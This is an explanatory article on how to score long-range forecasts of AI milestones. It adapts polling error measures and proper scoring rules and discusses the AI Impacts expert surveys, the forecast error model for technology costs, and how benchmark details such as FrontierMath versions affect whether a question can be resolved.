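# Scoring long-range forecasts of AI milestones, and what polling error measures can and cannot contribute

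## How polls are scored, and what a milestone forecast is

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often name a milestone and a year. A milestone is a stated capability or result that AI systems either have or have not reached by a given date, such as a score of 90% on a particular test. Suppose a forecaster writes in 2026 that AI will reach that score by the end of 2029, and it does so in the middle of 2032. The forecast was off by two and a half years. Judging it also requires knowing whether that is a large error for a forecast of this kind, and whether the forecaster was certain of 2029 or offered it as the middle of a wide range.

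Election polling is a natural place to look for a way to score AI forecasts. Pollsters publish figures before a vote, the vote gives a definite result, and survey researchers have had standard measures of the gap between the two since 1949. They can also compare that gap with the margin of error, which follows from the way pollsters draw their samples. Whether the measures and the margin of error can be applied to AI forecasts depends on the assumptions behind each.

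### The sampling margin

A pollster wants to know what share of a population supports a candidate, but can interview only a small part of it. If chance alone decides who gets an interview, the share in the sample will differ from the share in the population by an amount that probability theory can describe. Write p for the share, as a proportion, and n for the number of respondents. For a simple random sample, Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, give the margin as

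1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the sample share varies from one random sample to the next. The factor is 1.96 because about 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. If the pollster repeated the survey many times, with a fresh random sample from the same population each time, about 95% of the samples would give a share within the margin of the true one.

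The margin is widest when p is one half, where it is close to 1/√n. The familiar published figures come from this case. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, calculates 5 percentage points for 400 respondents, 4 for 625 and 3 for 1,111. Most real polls use clusters, strata or weights, and Le and colleagues note that these designs usually have a larger margin than the simple formula gives.

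In the 2008 US presidential election, for example, ABC News and the Washington Post put Barack Obama at 53% and John McCain at 44% in their final estimate, based on interviews with 2,304 likely voters between October 31 and November 3. The result, in whole numbers, was 53 to 46. The square root of 2,304 is 48, so the simple margin of error on one candidate's share is 1.96 × 0.5/48, or about 2 points. Even in this well-run poll, the pollsters had to construct the population they were measuring, because the full body of voters does not exist until Election Day, as Langer, Craighill and colleagues point out in *Best Practices in Pre-Election Polling*. The two organisations used 14 different models of who would turn out.

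### Three measures of a poll's error

The standard measures of polling error came out of the 1948 election, when the major polls wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman. The Social Science Research Council assembled a committee that reported on the mistake within five weeks. The statistician Frederick Mosteller wrote the chapter on measuring the error and proposed eight ways of doing it. Two of them have dominated since, according to *A Review and Proposal for a New Measure of Poll Accuracy* (Martin, Traugott and Kennedy, 2005).

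Mosteller's measure 3 is the average absolute difference between each candidate's share in the poll and in the vote. For the ABC poll the differences are 0 and 2 points, so measure 3 is 1 point. Measure 5 is the error in the lead. The poll had Obama ahead by 9 points and he won by 7, so measure 5 is 2 points. The sign of measure 5 shows which side the poll favoured, though many evaluations leave it out.

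Martin and colleagues added a measure that works with odds. Let r and d be the Republican and Democratic shares in the poll, and R and D the shares in the vote. Then

A = ln[(r/d) / (R/D)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. A value of zero means that the poll and the vote had the same ratio of Republicans to Democrats; a negative value means that the poll leaned Democratic and a positive one that it leaned Republican. The logarithm makes equal errors in the two directions equal in size. For the ABC poll the odds are 44/53, or 0.830, against 46/53, or 0.868, in the vote. The ratio of the two is 0.957 and A is about −0.04.

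A has a sampling margin too. Martin and colleagues give its variance as 1/(nrd), where n now counts only respondents who chose one of the two candidates, and r and d are the candidates' shares of that group. For the ABC poll, the 95% range is about 0.08 on either side of zero, so its A of −0.04 is well inside. Their example is a poll of 900 people that had the Republican 6 points ahead before Alabama's 2002 election for governor, which was almost a tie. Its A is 0.138, just inside the 95% range of 0.143 on either side of zero, so even a miss of nearly 6 points was not firm evidence of bias in a poll of that size.

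Near a tie, a quarter of A is roughly the error in one candidate's share of the two-party vote. Panagopoulos (2021), in *Accuracy and Bias in the 2020 U.S. General Election Polls*, uses this conversion to turn an average A of −0.069 for the final national polls of 2020 into about 1.7 percentage points.

The choice of measure can change how a poll ranks against others. Panagopoulos reports an average error of 1.5 points on both measure 3 and measure 5 for the final national polls of 2008. The ABC poll was better than average on measure 3, with an error of 1 point, but worse than average on measure 5, with an error of 2 points. The polling firm American Research Group puts the average size of A that year, ignoring sign, at 0.037, and the ABC poll was slightly worse than that average too.

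Much of the argument among specialists is about respondents who say they are undecided. Langer and colleagues object to judging polls by the lead at all, because a poll with Obama at 9%, McCain at 2% and 89% undecided would have had the lead exactly right. That poll scores well only on the raw lead, since measure 3 gives it an error of 44 points and its A is about −1.4. Martin and colleagues make a similar complaint about measure 5, using the example of a 60–40 election. A poll that finds 30% to 20%, with half the sample undecided, has the right ratio and an A of zero, but its lead is 10 points too small.

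Kline and Stout (2009), in *Measuring Polling Bias in 2008*, defend measure 5. They were looking for voters who hide their opposition to a Black candidate by claiming to be undecided, and they imagine two elections in which the same 10% of the electorate does this. In one, the candidate polls 40 to 45 and loses 42.5 to 57.5; in the other, he polls 25 to 60 and loses 27.5 to 72.5. Measure 5 is 10 points both times, whereas A, calculated from the same figures, falls from 0.18 to 0.09. Both measures therefore rest on an assumption about how undecided voters will vote. A suits elections in which they split as other voters do, while measure 5 suits those in which they mostly choose one side.

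Pollsters now typically score polls by their error on the lead. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, reviewed 611 polls from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign. *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reports an average absolute error of 3.3 points on the lead and an average signed error of 2.7 points towards the Democrats. The two figures are close because most of the polls missed in the same direction. The task force also divided each poll's error by its published margin of error, to put small and large samples on one scale.

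### Setting the error against the margin

That division raises a technical point, because the published margin belongs to one candidate's share and the error belongs to the lead. The lead needs a margin of its own, and Le and colleagues show a simple way to get it. Give each respondent a number: +1 for Obama, −1 for McCain, 0 for anything else. The average of these numbers is the lead. Their squares equal 1 for everyone who chose either man, so the average square is p₁ + p₂, the two shares added together. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and the margin on the lead is therefore

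1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

With shares of 0.53 and 0.44 and a sample of 2,304, the margin of error on the lead is 4.0 points, about twice the margin on a single share. It is larger because a sample that happens to contain too many Obama supporters will usually contain too few McCain supporters, and both errors push the lead in the same direction.

A common shortcut for estimating the margin of error on a lead is to double the published margin for each candidate. Pew Research Center, for example, pairs a 3-point margin on each candidate with a 6-point margin on the difference. Franklin shows that doubling overstates the margin when many respondents prefer other candidates. In a 2007 poll of 735 Republican primary voters in North Carolina, Rudy Giuliani had 31% and Newt Gingrich 25%. Doubling gives a margin of 7.2 points, so Giuliani's 6-point lead looks like noise, but the correct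 margin is 5.4 points, which is smaller than the lead.

*2016 Presidential Statewide Polling*, a study of US state polls, calls a poll statistically accurate if its error on the lead, by Mosteller's measure 5, is no larger than its margin of error. If sampling were the only source of error, 95% of polls should meet this standard. Of 331 state polls in the last three weeks of the 2012 campaign, 94% did. Of 539 in 2016, only 77% did, and 90% of the failures erred towards the Democrat, which is hard to attribute to chance.

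The 95% pass rate holds only if the error on the lead is compared with the margin for the lead. The ABC poll's 2-point error is well within that margin, 4.0 points, but barely within the 2.04-point margin for a single share. If the narrower margin were applied to the lead, perfect random samples of that size would pass about 68% of the time. The 94% pass rate for 2012 therefore fits the wider margin much better.

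To grade AI forecasts as pollsters grade polls, one would have to use this same test, which compares the error on the lead with a sampling margin that 95% of polls are expected to fall within. Anyone can calculate the error from a prediction and an outcome, but the 95% comes from random sampling. That rate is optimistic even for polls. Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* finds that about 23% of 10,443 American polls missed by more than the margin on the lead.

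### The forms a milestone forecast takes

A pollster always publishes a set of shares, but someone who forecasts a milestone can choose among several kinds of statement, and that choice determines what error can be calculated later. The table uses the invented test from above and assumes that the best AI system scores 81% at the end of 2029 and first reaches 90% in mid-2032.

| Form of forecast | Example, written in 2026 | Comparison with the outcome |
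|---|---|---|
| Value on a fixed date | The best score at the end of 2029 will be 90% | 9 points too high |
| Single date | AI will reach 90% at the end of 2029 | Two and a half years too early |
| Probability by a date | 70% that AI reaches 90% by the end of 2031 | 70% for something that did not happen |
| Quantiles | 25% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029, 75% by the end of 2032 | The event fell between the 50% and 75% quantiles |
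| Full predictive distribution | A probability for every year, with 5% on 2032 and some left over for "never" | 5% on the year in which it happened |

The outcome is what happened, in the forecast's terms: the value on the date, the date of the event, or the fact that the event has not yet occurred. A quantile is a value or date that the forecaster thinks the outcome will fall below with a stated probability. The 50% quantile is the median. A predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible value or date.

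The last four examples in the table could all come from one person with one set of beliefs. Anyone who has the full distribution can read off the median, the other quantiles and the probability for any deadline, but a single one of these figures is not enough to recover the distribution. A bare "2029" might be the median of a distribution that runs from 2027 to 2060, or a firm conviction. Readers cannot tell which from the year alone, or from being told that the forecast was "two and a half years too early".

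Polling measures of error apply easily to forecasts of a value or a single date. The ABC poll was off by 2 points on McCain, and the forecast of the test score was off by 9 points. A forecast of a value on a fixed date is most like a poll, because the date always arrives and there is always something to measure. The error in a predicted date may not be measurable, because the event may not have happened yet. If the test score had still been below 90% at the end of 2031, we could have said at that point only that the forecast was off by at least two years.

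### Scoring a probability

Poll shares and probabilities are both percentages, but they are scored against different kinds of outcomes. A poll that puts Obama at 53% can match his share of the vote exactly. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, the outcome is scored as 1 if it arrives by then and 0 if it doesn't, so it can never equal the forecast of 0.7.

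Scoring a milestone forecast by its absolute gap from the outcome, as the polling measure does, is a bad idea because it can reward forecasters for misstating the probability they believe. For a 70% forecast, the gap is 0.3 if the milestone arrives in time and 0.7 if it does not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a public forecasting website, explains the problem with a fair die. Suppose that a player's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, with higher scores better. This score is 1 minus the absolute gap, so it ranks forecasts the same way as the pollsters' absolute error. The chance of a six is about 17%. A player who says 17% can expect an average score of 0.72, but a player who says 5% can expect 0.80, so players score better by understating a chance they know.

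The same fault appears with a milestone. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can work out the average penalty to expect for each probability they might state. In the table below, a lower penalty is better.

| Stated probability | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
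| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Forecasters scored by absolute error do best by claiming certainty. If q is the forecaster's belief and p the probability they state, the expected error is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which equals q + p(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is always at one end. Stating 100% minimizes the expected error for any belief above one half, and stating 0% minimizes it for any belief below one half. This problem is limited to probabilities, and absolute error is still useful for scoring a stated median for a single value or date.

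A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Absolute error on a probability is improper. The other two columns of the table come from the two best-known proper rules for yes-or-no questions.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the milestone arrives in time and 0.49 if it does not. Squaring removes the incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when the forecaster states their belief and grows as p moves away from q in either direction. The second term depends only on the forecaster's own uncertainty,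 and at a belief of 70% it is the 0.21 in the table.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. (Metaculus leaves off the minus sign, so higher scores are better there.) A forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if the answer is yes and 1.20 if it is no. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats near-certain forecasts. Metaculus compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. The 99.9% forecast scores about 0.009 better if the answer is yes, but it scores 6.9 instead of 4.6 if the answer is no. The Brier score for a wrong forecast at either level is just under the maximum of 1. A forecaster who states 100% and is wrong has an infinite log score, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast later. Metaculus avoids this by restricting forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

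A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy in expectation, but an exaggerated forecast can easily score better on a single question. Suppose two forecasters both believe a milestone has a 70% chance of arriving in time, but one reports 70% and the other 90%. If it does arrive in time, as both think more likely than not, the exaggerator gets the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.09. Honest forecasts reliably score better only over many questions, which is why Metaculus describes scores on individual questions as not very informative.

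Scoring a probability for one deadline also ignores near misses. The forecast of 70% by the end of 2031 has a Brier score of 0.49 whether the milestone arrives six months late or in 2060. Scoring the full distribution takes the date into account. The log score can do this, and the forecaster who put 5% on 2032 scores −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, if the milestone arrives that year. For continuous quantities, Metaculus applies the logarithm to the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual value, and it adds a small constant to every curve to limit the penalty. Even then, the log score depends only on the forecast for the exact year or value that occurred, so probability placed on the year before earns no credit. The continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, does give credit for coming close, as do related scores for quantiles.

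## Why a sampling margin does not measure the error of a milestone forecast

Researchers who survey experts about an AI milestone average the answers and publish the average with a 95% interval, much as pollsters do. The interval covers only the error from surveying a sample instead of every expert. Pollsters can test a poll against its margin of error because voters decide the election, so a poll that every voter answered truthfully would match the result. Surveying every AI researcher in the world would reduce the sampling margin to zero but leave the date of the milestone as uncertain as before.

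### Three uncertainties

Suppose 1,600 experts each name the year they expect AI to reach some milestone. Their answers average 2050, with a standard deviation of 20 years. The standard error of the average is 20/√1,600, or 0.5 years, so the sampling margin is about one year either way. If AI then reaches the milestone in 2035, the average was 15 years too late, or 30 standard errors.

A poll that missed by 30 standard errors would have to be fraudulent or badly flawed. For this forecast, the number 30 is not evidence against it, because the standard error measures only sampling uncertainty, the chance variation that comes from which 1,600 experts happened to answer.

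Forecast uncertainty describes what the experts think may happen. Suppose that each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 15 years around their own date. Averaging all 1,600 predictive distributions gives one pooled distribution. Its variance is the average variance within each expert's forecast plus the variance between experts, 15² + 20² = 625, so its standard deviation is 25 years. The miss is 0.6 of these standard deviations. If the pooled distribution is roughly normal, it gave a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive in 2035 or earlier.

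| Experts who answered | Standard error of the average | Miss in standard errors | Standard deviation of the pooled forecast | Miss in those standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 year | 15 | 25 years | 0.6 |
| 1,600 | 0.5 years | 30 | 25 years | 0.6 |
| 6,400 | 0.25 years | 60 | 25 years | 0.6 |

Recruiting more experts makes the same miss look worse in the third column, although the forecast and the event have not changed. The last column stays the same, but it doesn't measure forecast quality either, because anyone can make a miss look small by spreading probability over several centuries. Penalizing that requires a proper scoring rule.

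Measurement uncertainty is uncertainty about what the outcome was. One careful judge might date the milestone to 2034 and another to 2036 because they read its definition differently or tested the AI system in different ways. Pollsters can mostly ignore this problem because election officials count the votes, but AI forecasters have to deal with it when they write the question.

### What the AI Impacts surveys report

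AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its best-known question is about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to think about feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

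*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) combines respondents' answers into a single headline date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to those three points. They then use each respondent's curve to find the probability that the milestone will have arrived by a given year, and take the mean across respondents. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

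They average probabilities because averaging years would give misleading results. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers from 2023. Among respondents who gave a number of years until a 50% chance, the median was 20 and the mean was 1,310, because a few people had entered enormous numbers. He also found that the gamma curve can distort individual answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance by a date 150 years away, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. But the pooled forecast hardly changed when he refitted the data with curves that pass through all three points.

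In the pooled 2023 forecast, high-level machine intelligence had a 20% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. That 79-year range is the forecast uncertainty, which includes disagreement between respondents. The published graph also shows a much narrower 95% band around the pooled curve. Researchers usually calculate such a band by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from their respondents, with repeats allowed, recalculate the curve, and repeat the process many times. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2019 survey report, used 10,000 such samples for its bands.

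The band is therefore a sampling margin. Grace and colleagues warn in a caption that it is narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, and that respondents' predictions had not converged. Adamczewski points out that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. Even the middle 70% of respondents gave dates from 7 to 50 years ahead for a 50% chance of the milestone. He drops the bootstrap band from his own graphs and shades the middle half of the individual curves instead.

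Sampling margins and forecast ranges are easy to confuse because both appear in the same work. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) chart each milestone with a bar running from its 25% date to its 75% date, and note that these bars show the participants' uncertainty, not the uncertainty of the estimate. The bars are the relevant intervals for judging a forecast. If machines reached the threshold in 2032, they would be 15 years ahead of the 2047 median and far outside any sampling margin. But the pooled forecast gave a 20% chance to 2031 or earlier, so an arrival about that early would be roughly a one-in-five event under the forecast.

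### Shifts between surveys and between questions

The four surveys give these dates for a 50% chance. The second column of dates comes from a separate question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Year of survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
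| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

(Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey. The researchers later cleaned the data and changed their code slightly, which moved the date by a year.)

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, after moving only one year in the previous six. The sampling margin is useful here because the question is whether researchers' opinions really changed. Grace and colleagues found the difference significant (p = 0.0001) among respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals, up from two in 2022, but respondents from the added ones held similar views to those from the original two.

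The shift also guarantees a minimum error. The two medians, 2060 and 2047, are 13 years apart, and high-level machine intelligence can arrive on only one date, so at least one median will be wrong by six and a half years or more. This is known years before anyone can observe the outcome, but neither survey's sampling margin reflects it.

AI Impacts collected the answers to its newest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account in Portfolio, says that 2,052 people replied to invitations sent to 19,874 email addresses, and that 1,580 remained after the researchers removed those invited by mistake. About 10% of the people contacted chose to answer, so the respondents were not a random sample, and the margin for a random sample holds only if they think much as the other 90% do. Grace and colleagues checked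 for this problem in the 2023 survey and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts also suspects that the new survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places from which the survey draws its names.

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. AI Impacts gives half of its respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asks how many years it will take to reach each. The other half get fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and give a probability for each. Someone with a settled probability distribution over dates would describe the same curve either way. In 2023, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years among respondents who gave years, and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities.

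The raw answers show the same conflict. In Adamczewski's analysis, people asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years. People asked for probabilities gave a median of 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. The researchers assigned the two versions at random, so differences in who answered can't plausibly explain a gap this large. AI Impacts weights the versions equally, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know which is more accurate.

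The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is larger still, 69 years in 2023 and 56 in 2024, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Part of the gap may come from the surrounding questions. Before answering about all occupations, respondents consider four particular ones, including surgeon and truck driver, and think of a job that might be among the last to be automated. Only the question about tasks tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption. Adamczewski pools the two questions into one forecast and gets a 50% date of 2073, though he concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". That description seems fair, since the experts' answer depends so heavily on the form of the question.

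### Errors that polls share

Polling has a milder version of the problem, which researchers can measure because elections keep providing results to check polls against. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. For each poll, they subtracted the Republican share of the actual two-party vote from the share in the poll.

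The typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, was about 3.5 points. Simple random sampling would have produced 1.9. An honest 95% range was therefore about 7 points on either side, twice what most pollsters published. Results varied by office:

| Election | Typical error | Share of results inside the 95% sampling margin |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | 3.7 points | 71% |
| Governor | 3.9 points | 72% |
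| President, by state | 2.5 points | 87% |

The researchers then split the error into a part shared by all polls of the same election and a part that varied from poll to poll. In races for the Senate and for governor, the shared part averaged about 2 points in size, as large as the sampling error. They suggest that it comes from methods pollsters have in common. Telephone polls all miss people without telephones, and firms tend to predict turnout and correct for refusals in similar ways. An unexpected surge of young voters would therefore push their errors in the same direction.

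Averaging many polls does not remove an error they share. If the 3.7-point error in Senate polls were independent from poll to poll, averaging 25 polls would divide the error by five, to 0.7 points. But polls of the same Senate race differed among themselves by only about 2.6 points, and the rest of the error was common to them, so an average of 25 would still miss by around 2.7 points.

The 1,600 experts in the invented survey are in much the same position as those 25 polls. They read the same papers and watch the same systems improve, so their errors are unlikely to cancel. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that cost forecasts for American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. A larger panel from the same profession would presumably have reduced the margin of error without correcting the mistake.

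### A margin taken from past errors

Nobody can know the shared error of the next election beforehand, but Shirani-Mehr and colleagues propose that pollsters include the average shared error from earlier elections in the published margin. The same idea works for any kind of forecast that people have made many times before. A forecaster can collect past forecasts made by the same method, measure how far each one missed, and use the range that held 95% of the errors as the margin. This margin includes every source of error that affected those forecasts, whether or not anyone can explain it.

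The past forecasts used to estimate a margin of error must have been made as far ahead as the new forecast. Polls taken three months before an election miss by more than polls taken in the final weeks, and technology forecasts may be made 10 or 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond worked out how the margin should grow with the forecast horizon and tested the result on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and DNA sequencing.

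They start from a generalised version of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each year. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and nₜ is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent because next year's cost starts from this year's cost. In the more traditional model, a straight trend line with noise around it, one year's shock has no effect on later years, so the model understates uncertainty about the distant future.

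To forecast τ years ahead, they take the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it from the latest cost. Two things go wrong. The shocks over the next τ years add up, and since their variances add, they contribute τK². The estimated drift is also slightly off, with variance K²/m, and multiplying that mistake by τ years contributes τ²K²/m. The sum is K²(τ + τ²/m). Because K has to be estimated from the same short record, a correction factor comes in front, and the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

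(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

At short horizons the τ term dominates and the typical error grows with the square root of time. Once τ exceeds m, the error in the drift takes over and growth is closer to proportional. The square root of the formula gives the typical error in units of K:

| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
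| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 6.0 |

Multiplying one-year errors by the square root of 20, about 4.5, gives too small an estimate of 20-year errors. When the trend is estimated from five years of changes, the right multiplier is 9.1.

Over 38 years of data, the logarithm of transistor cost fell by 0.50 a year, with K at 0.24. Extending that trend for ten years predicts a fall in cost by a factor of about 150. The 95% margin on the logarithm is 2.03 × 0.24 × √(10 + 100/37), or about 1.7, where 2.03 comes from Student's t distribution. The cost should therefore fall by a factor of between 26 and 840. At 0.50 a year, 1.7 equals about three and a half years of progress, which is a rough estimate of the margin on the date at which transistors would reach a given price.

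Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past year using only the data available at that time. They did this for every technology and every possible starting year, using only the five latest yearly changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the size the formula predicted, much as the pollsters' task force divided each poll's error by its published margin. If the model is right, these scaled errors should follow the same distribution, whether the forecast is for beer one year ahead or transistors fifteen years ahead.

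Shocks in successive years tended to go in the same direction, which makes long-range errors larger than the simple formula predicts. An added parameter, θ, accounts for this, and with θ large enough the predicted errors fitted the observed ones well. A θ of 0.5, for instance, widens a long-range margin by about a third. Some of the technologies had gone through clear breaks in trend, and the hindcast errors include those breaks. The method can therefore produce statements such as a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

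The count of 6,391 forecasts somewhat overstates the evidence behind the test. Forecasts of the same technology from neighbouring years share most of their shocks, so the independent evidence is closer to 53 histories than to several thousand forecasts. The study also began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop.

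### What must hold for AI

For expert forecasts of AI, the most obvious obstacle is a shortage of past errors. AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016, so its 20-year forecasts cannot be scored before 2036, and high-level machine intelligence has no outcome yet at any horizon. Some of the survey's narrower milestones have come due, but only at short horizons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The errors that can be measured also share causes. For estimating a shared error, a hundred milestone forecasts made in 2016 are more like a hundred polls of one election than polls of a hundred different elections, because they all depended on what happened to computing and investment over the following decade.

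Error should be easier to measure for extrapolated trends, because anyone with a long enough series can test them against past data without waiting. The unit has to keep the same meaning throughout the series. Farmer and Lafond chose cost per unit because it is comparable across technologies, but they still had trouble with television sets, which improved greatly in quality while their price fell. The price of a fixed amount of computation would suit their method. A test score suits it less well, since it cannot pass 100% and researchers tend to replace a test once AI systems do well on it. Whoever runs the analysis also has to choose the series before anyone knows which of them improved, or the margin will be too narrow.

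A margin borrowed from past technologies also depends on which technologies are chosen. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with the typical shock, K, equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A percentage margin taken from chemicals, whose costs mostly fell by less than 10% a year, would be far too small for something that improves as fast as transistors. The difference is much smaller when the margin is expressed in years. On the fitted line, a typical shock equals about 0.96 years of progress at an improvement rate of 0.1 and 0.80 years at a rate of 0.5. A margin in years may therefore carry over to AI better than a percentage margin, though nobody can confirm that from the costs of other technologies.

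All of this assumes that future shocks will come from the same process as past ones, which many AI researchers doubt. In both 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. If it is, margins built from the history of transistors and solar panels will be too narrow when the forecasts matter most.

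## Writing and resolving a milestone question so that it can be scored

Past forecasting errors can be measured only if the forecasts can be checked, and many old long-range forecasts can't be. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He searched for existing evaluations and commissioned a new one, but concluded that he could learn little from any of them. He gives seven reasons, including some problems that a question writer can prevent.

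| Obstacle | What the question writer can do |
|---|---|
| The forecast is too vague to judge | Prevent it by defining every term and threshold |
| The facts needed to check it are missing, private or unreliable | Reduce the risk by naming a source and a substitute |
| The forecaster gave no degree of confidence | Prevent it by asking for a probability or quantiles |
| There is no baseline to compare it with | Usually prevent it by recording a simple forecast on the same day |
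| Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate | Help by fixing a scoring date and a proper scoring rule |
| Nobody can tell what made some forecasts better | Very little, since this takes an experiment that assigns methods at random |
| Past exercises may not resemble the forecasts people now need | Very little |

One vague forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so the forecast came true if chess counts, but it failed on most other readings.

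A precisely worded forecast can still be hard to score. A 1967 forecast said that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Censuses are much more durable than AI tests, whose developers may correct, extend or abandon them within a year or two.

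### Fixing the terms

A test score depends on more than the system that takes the test. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes it, in slightly fuller notation, as

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where θ is the system's ability, p the prompts and software around it, r the computing budget for answering, j the judge or grading procedure, and ε noise. The function h changes with each version of the test. Costa uses the formula for bookkeeping and does not estimate it, but it is a good checklist. If a question leaves p, r or j open, two people can run the same test on the same system and get different outcomes.

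Suppose someone had asked in July 2025 whether AI would score at least 85% on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of June 2026. FrontierMath is a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Tier 4, its hardest part, had 50 research-level problems at the time. The question has a test, a threshold and a date, but a judge would need much more detail to resolve it.

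The writer should first describe the capability in plain words, because the test is only a proxy for it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that inside OpenAI and Google, AI systems manage much shorter pieces of real research than test results suggest. If the forecaster cares about research mathematics, the writer should state that in the question and then specify that a FrontierMath score will resolve it. A later reader can then distinguish a bad forecast from a poorly chosen test.

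A milestone question should also specify the benchmark's version, because a milestone depends on the score and a new version can change it. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed another 7. If no system could get credit for any of those 19, the highest possible score on the original 50 was 62%, so the 85% milestone was out of reach however capable AI became. On the new version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 88% on the day of release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). All the scores went up, though the ranking of models hardly changed.

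The question also has to specify which tools the model can use and its limit on tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process. Epoch lets a model run Python code and use up to 1,000,000 tokens. It raised that limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out. Anyone who forecast in July 2025 under the rules at the time was predicting performance with a tenth of the tokens allowed at the deadline.

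The next step is to name the source that decides the outcome, since companies also test their own models. OpenAI's FrontierMath results came from a different procedure and may have used more computing power, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The named source also makes choices that can affect the score. When technical failures kept Google's Gemini 3 Pro from finishing 3 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, Epoch marked them wrong. The model solved 9 problems, or 19%, and one more would have taken it past 20%.

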